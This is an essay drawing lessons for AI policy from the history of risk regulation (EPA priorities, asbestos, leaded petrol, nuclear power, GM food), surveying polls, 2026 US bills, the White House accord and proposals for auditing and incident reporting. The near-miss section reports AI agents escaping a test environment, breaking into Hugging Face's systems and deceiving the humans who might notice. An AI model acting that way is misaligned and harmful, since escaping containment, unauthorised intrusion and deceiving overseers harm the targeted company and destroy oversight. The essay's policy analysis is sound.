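The EPA report *Unfinished Business* (1987) compared the agency's priorities with its experts' judgement. About 75 of its managers and specialists ranked 31 environmental problems by the cancer, other illness, ecological damage and economic harm they caused. They placed indoor radon (a natural radioactive gas), other indoor air pollution, the thinning ozone layer and global warming among the greater dangers, but the agency was doing little about them. The EPA spent far more on hazardous waste sites, which the experts thought less dangerous.

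The EPA's programmes matched public opinion more closely. A summary on EJnet lists chemical waste and chemical plant accidents among the public's high concerns at the time, and indoor air pollution and global warming among its low ones. *Comparing perceptions of risk* compares the experts' priorities with a March 1990 poll that showed a similar pattern, in which 66 percent of Americans called hazardous waste sites a "very serious" problem but only 17 percent said the same of radon. The agency's Science Advisory Board had a committee of 39 scientists and other experts review the work, and the board's report, *Reducing Risk* (1990), proposed changes. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, cited the board's finding that the agency's funding followed public opinion more than science.

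This is good evidence that public concern influenced priorities, but it doesn't show that the priorities were wrong. The 1987 report called the pattern "not necessarily inappropriate", since some risks may have been low only because the agency was controlling them. The experts had also ignored how much it would cost to reduce each risk and whether people had accepted it voluntarily. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, stresses that Congress had written many of the agency's priorities into law and that the agency's data were often poor. Voters probably influenced the agency mostly through those laws rather than directly.

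Public opinion explains much less in Britain. In *The Government of Risk* (2001), Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin compare British controls on nine risks, including radon, pesticide residues, dangerous dogs, local roads and convicted paedophiles. They consider three explanations for why some controls were much stricter than others. The government might step in only where people can't protect themselves through markets or lawsuits, it might do what the public wants, or it might serve the best-organised groups.

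No explanation worked for all of the risks. *Explaining risk regulation regimes* (Hood, Rothstein and colleagues, 1999), an earlier study of four of them, found that public opinion and organised interests both mattered and sometimes pulled in opposite directions. Only the controls on dogs came close to the minimum that economists might recommend. That is surprising, because Britain's standard example of a panicky law is the Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991, which Parliament rushed through after a series of widely reported attacks. But nobody can avoid being bitten by a stranger's dog by shopping around, so there was a good case for some law. It is less clear whether banning pit bull terriers and three other types was a good way to prevent bites. The rate of hospital admissions for dog bites in England more than doubled between 1998 and 2018.

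Radon is the opposite case. Experts blamed it for about 2,500 deaths a year in Britain, but the government mostly left householders to deal with it while tightly controlling the smaller risk from pesticide residues. In *Demoting the ruler of shaky kingdom* (2002), his review of the book for Times Higher Education, John Adams suspected that the government ignored radon because the risk was not really significant. Most radiation specialists disagree with him, but he has a point that anyone who calls a rule too weak or too strict is relying on somebody's estimate of the danger.

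Even when the public forces a government to act, officials have a lot of say in what happens next. *Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) describes how Britain responded to public anger about released paedophiles. A 1997 law made the police keep a register of offenders, but the authorities kept it mostly secret, partly for fear of vigilantes. Police and probation officers also adopted written checklists, which were meant to improve decisions but also gave officials a defence if a registered offender committed another crime.

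In *Risk, Regulation and Crisis*, Lodge (2011) compared food scandals in Denmark, Germany and the United States. In all three countries, most proposals in the newspapers were for tighter official control, yet the governments responded differently. Newspapers are an imperfect record of what the public wants, but the study suggests that an outcry can make a government act without determining what it does.

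### Is Europe more cautious than America?

The dispute over GM food gave Europe a reputation for being more cautious than the United States. The political scientist David Vogel made the more careful claim that American rules on health, safety and the environment were generally stricter until about 1990 and European ones have generally been stricter since, according to a summary in The Regulatory Review. If so, a general change in public attitudes might explain a lot about regulation.

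In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005), Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues doubted that famous cases could show whether Europe or the United States regulated risk more strictly. They compiled a list of 2,878 risks from earlier research, drew 100 at random and compared European and US rules on each for every year from 1970 to 2004. They scored a risk +1 in a year when Europe was stricter, −1 when the United States was, and 0 when neither was or they couldn't tell.

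Over the whole period, the average score was very close to zero. Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States, but the average rose by only 0.06 between the first five years and the last five when the researchers gave less weight to uncertain scores. A switch from stricter American rules to stricter European ones on three of 100 risks would produce that change (3 × 2 ÷ 100 = 0.06). Europe became relatively stricter on 21 risks and the United States on 14. The two did not differ in any year on 33 risks, although the researchers had found no rules to compare for 12 of those.

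In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) add that only 5 percent of the risks fitted the full reversal Vogel described. Europe became more cautious about GM food and toxic chemicals, but the United States became more cautious about mad cow disease, tobacco smoke and fine particles in the air. They trace these differences mostly to particular crises and the people and institutions that dealt with them.

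The method measures only the written rules, ignoring how well they are enforced, and it gives trivial risks as much weight as deadly ones. Vogel could therefore still be right about the most important risks. But the results make it hard to believe that Europeans are simply more fearful and have stricter laws.

### How alarm spreads

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein offer an explanation in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) for why some crises lead to new laws and others don't. It begins with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In what they call an availability cascade, talk about a danger makes it easier to think of and so more believable, which leads more people to talk about it.

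Part of the process is reasonable, since people who know little about a danger learn from what others say. Suppose a chemical is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and each person has a piece of evidence that is right 60 percent of the time. The first two people honestly report that their evidence suggests danger. A third person's evidence suggests that the chemical is safe. The odds that it is dangerous are now:

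(0.6 ÷ 0.4) × (0.6 ÷ 0.4) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 1.5 to 1

The third person should therefore agree with the first two, and so should everyone after them. A thousand people may end up agreeing based on only two pieces of evidence. If the chemical is safe, there is a 16 percent chance (0.4 × 0.4) that both pieces were wrong and misled everyone else.

The other part is social. People who doubt the danger may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous, and politicians have even more reason to. Campaigners who understand this can start a cascade on purpose by publicising a vivid case. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs.

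One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where residents learned in 1978 that they lived beside a large chemical waste dump. The government moved hundreds of families away, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up such sites. Another example is Alar, a chemical that kept apples on the tree until they were ripe. In February 1989 the television programme *60 Minutes* reported that Alar could give children cancer, and apple sales collapsed. They think both reactions went far beyond the evidence.

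An experiment gives some support to the idea that vivid dangers make people ignore probability. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) asked people how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the description of the cancer was vivid, people offered about as much to remove a small risk as one ten times larger. They argue that governments under public pressure make the same mistake.

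A cascade is hard to recognise while it is happening, however, because people who have each read good evidence look much like people who are copying each other. Kuran and Sunstein can tell the difference in their examples only by comparing public opinion with what scientists concluded, and scientists can copy each other too. The examples are also ambiguous. The EPA estimated a smaller risk from Alar than campaigners had, but it still considered Alar a probable cause of cancer and ended its use on food. Some studies of Love Canal found signs of low birth weight among babies born near the dump. Kuran and Sunstein accept that cascades sometimes do good by drawing attention to a neglected danger. The theory is therefore better at explaining how alarm grows than at showing whether it is justified.

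### Asbestos and leaded petrol

Too little alarm can be much deadlier than too much. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, and Britain introduced dust controls for some asbestos factories in 1931. By 1960, researchers had linked asbestos to lung cancer and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that also killed people who had only lived near asbestos mines. Yet Britain did not ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999. About 5,000 people in Britain still die of asbestos-related diseases each year, mostly from exposure decades ago.

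Few people outside the industry worried about asbestos for most of that time. It was useful and widely used, and it killed people one at a time, 20 to 50 years after they were exposed. When the public became alarmed, the government moved faster. In July 1982 British television showed a documentary about Alice Jefferson, who was dying of mesothelioma after working briefly in an asbestos factory as a teenager. The government soon tightened the limits on exposure and required contractors to have a licence to remove asbestos. This looks very much like an availability cascade, and it probably saved lives.

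In the United States, the public and the courts pushed asbestos policy in different directions, leaving it too strict about old asbestos and too lenient about new asbestos. Worried parents and a 1986 law led schools to remove asbestos that was safely sealed in walls and ceilings, which could release more dust than leaving it alone. The EPA tried to ban nearly all asbestos products in 1989, but Heinzerling notes that a court overturned the ban two years later, partly because it disagreed with the agency's comparison of costs and benefits. The agency did not ban the type still in use until 2024.

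Leaded petrol caused an early scare in October 1924, when five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to tetraethyl lead, an additive that made engines run smoothly. Newspapers called it "loony gas", several places banned it, and the manufacturer suspended sales. But in 1926 an expert committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further research. The government did not fund that research, so industry-funded scientists did most of it for the next 40 years. Factories became safer and sales resumed, but cars spread lead through cities around the world.

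When the United States finally acted on leaded petrol, it did so mainly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers were fitting to reduce smog, rather than because people feared lead. According to *Learning Lessons* (The Wilson Quarterly, 1987), Congress treated smog as no less important than lead in the Clean Air Act of 1970, though lead was far more dangerous. In 1985 the EPA sharply cut the lead allowed in petrol after its economists calculated that the benefits would be several times the costs. The 1985 rule may be the best in the history of environmental regulation, and it owed more to cost-benefit analysis than to public anger. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 percent. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

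### Should experts decide?

Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, made the best-known case for protecting regulators from public pressure in his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*. As Lodge summarises the argument, an anxious public demands action, and officials respond by trying to remove the last trace of a risk at enormous cost, while public attention moves on. Breyer had seen this in a case he heard about a waste dump in New Hampshire, where the parties fought over whether to spend $9.3 million cleaning up the last of the soil. The site was a swamp where no children played, and it was already clean enough for a child to eat small amounts of dirt there on 70 days a year. The extra work would have raised this to 245 days.

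Breyer's solution was a small group of senior civil servants with experience in several agencies, who could move money from small risks to large ones without having to respond to the news. Sunstein and Kuran wanted similar protection for officials, as well as a public database of scientific findings on risk. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that people who ignore probability may overreact to a small risk, but may also treat a real one as if it didn't exist. This is one reason to want experts to correct both kinds of error.

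Paul Slovic replies that the public and experts often disagree about what matters, as well as about the facts. Slovic wrote in 1987 that there is "wisdom as well as error" in public attitudes. People may care whether those exposed to a risk agreed to it, whether those who profit from it are also in danger, and whether one accident could destroy a whole town. A count of expected deaths leaves out these concerns, and leaving them out is also a value judgement. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, argues that experts make such judgements as soon as they decide which harms to study. Jasanoff wants officials to ask from the start who is vulnerable, who benefits, and how anyone would find out if the experts were wrong.

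Slovic and Jasanoff seem right that these values are legitimate, but values can justify only so much. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that Germany's reactor closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. Even if Germans consider a death in a reactor accident ten times as bad as a death from coal smoke, a strong but not absurd preference, the closures would have had to prevent about 110 accident deaths a year to break even on deaths. Avoiding evacuations and contaminated land would add to the benefits, but hardly enough. Someone who supports the closures on these grounds probably has the facts wrong or hasn't considered the deaths from coal.

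Insulating regulators from the public has a mixed record too. France launched its large reactor programme in 1974 without a parliamentary debate, and by 1990 it was getting about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, with little air pollution. Japan's regulators were also well protected from the public, but not from the industry, whose influence over them contributed to the Fukushima accident. A committee of experts also cleared leaded petrol in 1926. Protecting officials from voters does little good if companies can still influence them. Breyer's group might have worked well on waste dumps, where the public was worried and the risks were small, but it is less clear how it would have learned about the dangers of asbestos in 1950.

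### What went with good rules?

Technologies that people dreaded more were generally regulated more strictly, with some large exceptions. Nuclear power was widely dreaded and strictly regulated, while nanotechnology drew little dread and few rules. But nobody regulated particle colliders, even though the feared outcome was the destruction of the Earth. The United States also regulated GM food lightly, although early American ratings put DNA technology high on dread. Dread doesn't predict much about the quality of regulation, since it accompanied some of the worst decisions, such as Germany's nuclear plant closures, and some very good ones, such as those on aviation safety.

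Signal events did more to determine when governments acted. Three Mile Island, mad cow disease, Fukushima and the 1982 documentary each came shortly before new rules or closures. These responses mostly worked well when they dealt with what had gone wrong. After Three Mile Island, American operators got better training, and after the fire at Browns Ferry, reactors got better fire protection. Other responses were a poor match for the event. Germany closed reactors after Fukushima, although the tsunami that struck Japan could not have happened in Germany. Mad cow disease helped bring about strict rules on GM maize, although the disease came from cattle feed. With leaded petrol, the authorities did fix the problem that had poisoned factory workers in 1924, but they missed the slow poisoning of everybody else, perhaps because only the dramatic part of the danger was visible in the accident.

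Distrust of regulators seems to make rules strict and then hard to relax, because people who distrust the authorities won't believe them when they call a rule unnecessary. Europe took more than 20 years to loosen its rules even for gene-edited crops. But trust also caused problems. The public trusted nanotechnology's scientists, and governments went years without collecting basic data. People also trusted assurances that asbestos and lead were safe, with far worse results. Some distrust is probably healthy, especially when the company that profits from a product also pays for the research on it.

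Governments find it easier to restrict a technology when the public sees no benefit in it. European shoppers saw none in GM food, so politicians lost few votes by restricting it, and the farmers in poorer countries who might have gained couldn't vote in Europe. Support for nuclear power, by contrast, grew when energy became scarce. Useful products can stay legal despite being deadly. Builders liked asbestos and drivers liked the smooth engines that leaded petrol gave them, and both products stayed legal long after scientists knew enough to worry. A lack of perceived benefit therefore predicts strict regulation quite well, but it can lead governments to overlook hidden losses as readily as it leads them to prevent harm.

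Moral opposition was strong only in the case of GM food. Such opposition would plausibly slow the revision of rules, because people who think a technology is wrong in itself have no reason to change their minds when it turns out to be safe. Europe was slow to revise its GM rules, which fits that prediction, but one case isn't enough to rule out other explanations.

Organised interests were active in nearly every case, and the results tended to be worst where only one side was organised. The lead and asbestos industries faced almost no organised opposition for decades, and both won long delays. In Europe, Greenpeace, organic farmers and worried supermarkets outmatched the seed companies over GM food, until large farm lobbies joined the campaign for gene editing. Utilities and their opponents were both well organised over American reactors, and the rules became very expensive but also fixed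 real faults. Whether both sides were organised may be the second most useful of the six predictors, after how well a rule fitted the failure that prompted it, but the evidence is thin.

All of this evidence is thin because there are so few cases. Suppose six technologies each ended up with either good or bad rules, and someone flipped a coin for each one. The flips would match every result, or get every one wrong, 1 time in 32. With six unrelated predictors, there would be about a 17 percent chance that at least one lined up perfectly in either direction by luck (1 − (31/32)⁶). The real predictors are also not independent, since dread, distrust and accidents tend to occur together.

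The cases are also famous, usually because something went wrong. Histories rarely cover mild worries that led to sensible rules. We also have to guess what would have happened otherwise in each case. American reactors might have had another meltdown under looser rules, and Golden Rice might have failed in the fields even without opposition.

Finally, rules can also affect fear. A label or a ban can suggest that a product is dangerous, as may have happened with GM food, but a rule that works can make the original fear look foolish, because the accident it prevented never appears in the statistics. A fairer test would start with a random list of risks, like the one Hammitt and colleagues used. It would record how worried people were before any rule existed, then measure how many lives each rule saved and what it cost.

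## What does this history imply for AI policy?

People who argue about AI policy often point to the same few earlier technologies and draw opposite lessons from them. Some think fear crippled nuclear power and will do the same to AI. Others think better safety rules would have prevented nuclear power's accidents, or that the public is right to slow down a technology it considers dangerous. Some researchers care less about how fast AI develops than about whether governments, courts and professions can cope with it.

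### Did fear cripple nuclear power?

The computer scientist Andrew Ng argues in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that oil companies spent years creating fear of nuclear energy, that exaggerated concern then held it back, and that millions of people died early from the air pollution of other energy sources. He accuses today's campaigners of testing messages on the public to find which ones turn people against AI. Reason's *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone* makes a similar argument and adds that opposition to genetic engineering slowed useful farm innovations.

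Germany is the best evidence for this view, since closing working reactors there probably caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. The American case is weaker because fear was only one of several causes. Costs were rising, and utilities had placed their last reactor order of the century before the Three Mile Island accident. The claim about oil companies also needs qualifying. An oil executive, Robert Anderson, helped pay for the founding of Friends of the Earth, which opposed nuclear power, but Gulf and Exxon both owned nuclear businesses in the 1970s.

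A bigger problem is that the lesson depends on the example chosen. Someone who started with asbestos or leaded petrol would conclude that people trust useful products too much. The nuclear comparison can't establish Ng's view that fears about AI are overblown, because that depends on how dangerous AI is.

Ng also supports a White House proposal to override state laws that limit AI development, arguing that one state could hold back the whole country. State restrictions on new nuclear reactors are a precedent for this worry, but each of those laws applied only in its own state. An AI company that sells the same model everywhere may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, so the argument is stronger for AI than for reactors. But this also means that one state's careful rules can protect people in the other 49 when Congress does nothing.

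The historical record supports the *Reason* article's remedies better than it supports the article's account of history. The article recommends showing people AI tools that solve real problems, and publishing independent audits of how people use AI models and with what results. Europeans who saw no benefit in GM food mostly rejected it whether or not they thought it was risky, so visible benefits would probably increase public acceptance of AI more than further reassurance would.

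### Would early rules prevent a backlash?

A 2025 article on Just Security, a law and policy website, draws on much the same nuclear history but calls for more oversight. It argues that one large AI disaster could turn the public against the technology and lead to heavy-handed rules, so people who want AI to succeed should want the government to prevent one. It recommends keeping government staff who can test advanced models, setting up a central system for reporting incidents, and agreeing in advance who does what in a crisis.

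The article cites an analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. Some of that decline would have happened anyway, given how far American orders had already fallen. But the basic argument doesn't depend on that figure, since stricter regulators in Japan might have prevented both the Fukushima accident and the shutdown that followed.

It is less certain that avoiding a disaster would preserve public support for AI. GM food met public opposition without one, and most Americans already expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) describes a more gradual process, seen with cars, television and the internet, in which problems accumulate, people lose trust and politicians respond with rules. This seems closer to what has happened with AI so far, although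 politicians don't always respond. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, uses social media as an example of Congress failing to act.

### Is it legitimate to slow a technology down?

Some campaigners want the public to slow AI down. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of one such movement, Team Human, which demands an international agreement to do so. The argument for such campaigns is partly about consent. People who never agreed to the risk of being killed by a technology have a reasonable claim to a say in how fast it develops, even if they estimate the danger poorly.

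How long earlier pauses on technologies lasted depended on what had to happen before work could resume. The molecular biologists who suspended some experiments in 1974 agreed on safety rules the next year and went back to work. Europe's moratorium on GM crops lasted more than five years but ended once the EU had rules for labelling and tracing them. California banned new reactors in 1976 until the country had a way to dispose of its nuclear waste, which it still lacks.

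Pollsters have asked people about pauses in AI development that would end under very different conditions. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September 2026 survey, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, found just under two-thirds in favour of a pause until safety was proven. Better testing could meet the first condition, but perhaps nothing could meet the second, so the second pause might become a permanent ban that few of its supporters had intended.

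A slowdown also needs to cover all the leading AI countries and companies. Germany could close its reactors whether or not France did the same, but if one country pauses AI, its rivals can carry on. Panellists at a Stanford discussion, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, thought competition between companies, and between the United States and China, made slowing down difficult. This is a good argument for an international agreement, which Team Human wants, but it doesn't show that one is achievable.

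### Institutions first

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object when the goal becomes preserving the status quo, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will adapt more slowly, so they want to reform institutions and make society more resilient. In medicine, they would ask how to test new drugs faster and more efficiently, since AI may soon discover more candidates than today's clinical trials can handle.

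*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Electricity is a good precedent for a policy of resilience. Early wiring started fires and killed people, and from the 1890s insurers, engineers and testing laboratories developed safety codes that made it much less dangerous. They learned from many small accidents, none of which could destroy a country. Resilience is an excellent policy for AI if the worst accident would also be small enough to recover from, but not if it could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

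Even institutions meant to be built calmly and in advance may need some public alarm to get funded. In 2004, Britain's two academies proposed a nanotechnology research centre, the kind of institution Kapoor and colleagues would presumably like. Few voters were worried about nanotechnology, so ministers lost nothing by leaving the centre unfunded.

### What people want and what governments have done

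Stronger AI rules have plenty of public support. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and just under half said it about competing with China.

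The 86 percent overstates how much agreement there is on an actual law. The question didn't mention who would set the standards or what they would cost, and only 6 percent of voters ranked AI among their top two issues in June. In a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), eight in ten voters preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China, but they were divided over who should regulate it. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, people's top choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by technology companies in fourth place.

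US oversight of AI safety is so far mostly voluntary. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety. In October, a federal task force told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord is nonbinding, but in December the companies and the task force agreed on deadlines for four of its main goals, according to a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

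California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), argues that how California carries out this law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

Proposals in Congress became much stricter during 2026. A House draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years, and one safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, the FRONTIER Act proposed independent audits and incident reporting for the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A Senate draft in September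 would let the federal government block models and, like the June draft, override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

By December there were three serious bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

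| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards, and the regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

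The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the 86 percent said they wanted, but most of it would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. It had one Republican backer, and the other two had none.

AI companies have made proposals too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, outlines a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. An earlier bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress was weaker. According to The Next Web in October, it would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

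The EU already has a binding law, the AI Act, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire, to December 2027 and August 2028. Britain wants an international agreement first. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced in November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. The compact would address the problem of rivalry more directly than any national bill, but it is still only a proposal.

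### People who fear AI may still want it in the army

More fear of AI does not always mean more support for restricting it. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, with equal samples from the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan and five EU countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). Participants rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

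The researchers then estimated how support for the six uses varied with each of several attitudes, holding the others constant. They had expected people who saw more risk in AI to support these uses less.

| One point higher on | Change in support for military AI |
|---|---|
| Benefits of AI to society | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use military force | +0.17 |
| Risks of AI to society | +0.10 |
| Confidence in the international order | +0.10 |
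| Trust in major powers | −0.02 |
| Moral objection to autonomous weapons | −0.01 |

The risk questions covered lost jobs, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence. People who worried more about these risks were slightly more willing to let the military use AI. This was true even of the fully autonomous weapon, the least popular use in every country. Moral objections reduced support for that weapon, but not for military AI in general.

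One explanation is that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous don't want an enemy to be the only one that has it. Another is that rating AI as a high risk partly reflects seeing it as important. Jungherr and colleagues say their survey can't distinguish between these two explanations. Some people may also choose high numbers whatever the question, which would make unrelated answers rise together. That could explain why confidence in the international order was also associated with more support, another result the researchers hadn't expected.

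Perceived risk had only a small effect, and people's views of AI's benefits mattered far more. The safest conclusion is that perceived risk doesn't reliably produce opposition. A government could respond to public fear by restricting civilian AI while building more military AI, and many of the people who are afraid might approve.

### What local people can block

Most people have no way to stop an AI company from training a model, but they can object to a building. The Reason article describes New Braunfels, Texas, where crews are building power plants to supply data centres. By July 2026 the dispute had reached state governments. A video in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) discusses a one-year ban on AI construction by New York's governor, Kathy Hochul.

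Something similar happened with nuclear power, when Americans who had no say over national energy policy could vote on reactors in their own state. People may likewise be directing their wider worries about AI at the one part of the industry they can control locally.

Some people may oppose local data centres because they dislike AI, but nobody has shown this. When Quinnipiac asked opponents of a local data centre for their reasons in March, it offered electricity costs, water use and noise, so people who simply disliked AI could not say so. A community might object just as much to a large warehouse that used the same amount of water and power. Pollsters could test this by describing the same building to everyone and telling only half of them that it was for AI.

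A company can satisfy data centre opponents who worry about their electricity bills by paying for its own power supply, but this would do nothing for those who worry about jobs or human extinction, and it wouldn't make the models safer. Local bans are also a blunt way to deal with dangerous AI, since they block data centres that serve hospitals along with those that train the most powerful models. Companies can build many AI data centres somewhere else, whereas a reactor has to be fairly close to the region it serves. Enough local refusals could still slow the whole industry if they made electricity or building sites scarce.

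Ng argues that data centres are very efficient for the work they do, so the public overestimates their environmental damage. Even if that is true, global efficiency does little to reassure residents of a town where electricity bills go up.

### Separating promotion from oversight

The earlier cases also suggest that an AI regulator should be separate from any agency that promotes the industry. Until 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress then split it, partly because few people trusted it to do both, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety. Until after the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted the industry. All three of the December bills risk repeating this mistake, because they would put the new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help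 American business.

Rivalry with China is the strongest reason to think this lesson might not apply. Governments want powerful AI for their own armies and spies, and perhaps no agency would be independent enough to stop a model that the military wants. But Congress took reactor regulation away from the Atomic Energy Commission during the Cold War, even though the commission also built nuclear weapons. A smaller worry is that a regulator with no responsibility for a technology's benefits may ignore them. Congress evidently shared this worry in 2024, when it told the nuclear regulator not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

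### Independent review

Particle colliders are the clearest example of laboratories choosing their own reviewers. The White House accord has a similar weakness, since the companies will hire the auditors who check them. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but after the Enron scandal Congress created a board to inspect those auditors. A similar board for AI auditors could make their audits more credible without waiting for a full government testing service.

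Even honest auditors may not know how to test an advanced AI. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Collider reviewers could rely on well-tested physics, and almost any panel of physicists would have reached the same verdict. AI specialists disagree so much that a review's verdict could depend on who is on the panel. It would help to publish the reviewers' disagreements and to pay some of them to argue that the model is dangerous, as Ord and colleagues proposed for colliders.

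### Investigating near misses

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. They realised what had happened in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer then urged the company to warn other plants, but the company didn't send the warning. Eighteen months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the operators made the same mistake. Aviation handles near misses better. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report them in confidence to NASA, which shares the lessons with the industry.

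AI has already had at least one serious incident to learn from. The Stanford HAI panel discussed an episode in which OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents worked together and took steps to deceive the humans who might notice. This was probably the hack that led House members in July to propose a power to shut down risky models. Outside researchers have since published forensic reports on it, which is much better than what happened after Davis-Besse.

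The speed of AI development could make such investigations less useful. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so fixing a flaw found in one plane can prevent accidents in thousands of others. An AI company may replace a model within months, and its successor may fail in a new way. Investigators can also learn from a near miss only if someone notices it, which is harder when the system hides what it did. Still, incident reporting seems the easiest of the five design choices to defend, because it is cheap and doesn't require experts to agree on how dangerous AI will become.

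### Revising rules on a schedule

Europe took more than 20 years to loosen its GM rules for gene-edited crops, even though breeders' methods had changed completely. A law that expires or requires a review on a fixed date makes politicians look at the evidence again, whether or not anyone is campaigning. The override of state laws in the June House draft, for example, would have expired after three years.

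AI may change too quickly for any fixed schedule. The 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act is short by the standards of GM food, but several generations of models could appear in that time. Regular reviews also give companies repeated chances to lobby for weaker rules. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties is a warning, because it came before those duties had applied to anyone and there was no evidence of how well they worked. It might be better to let the regulator tighten or relax technical standards at any time and require it to publish its reasons.

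### Earning trust

British ministers' mistaken assurances about BSE made later assurances about GM food much harder to believe, yet Britons bought GM tomato purée when it was cheap and clearly labelled. AI companies should be open about problems and, where possible, let people choose whether to use AI.

Companies are still far from earning the public's trust on AI. Gallup found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31 percent the year before. It doesn't help when AI executives change their positions on regulation. According to Brookings, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress to regulate AI in 2023 and told it in May 2025 that there was no need. By November 2026 he was proposing limits again.

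Public trust in AI companies is only worth having if the companies deserve it, as the history of asbestos shows. Even deserved trust may not calm the public, because someone can trust an AI company completely and still expect to lose their job to its product, whereas a shopper who believed the label on the tomato purée had little else to worry about.
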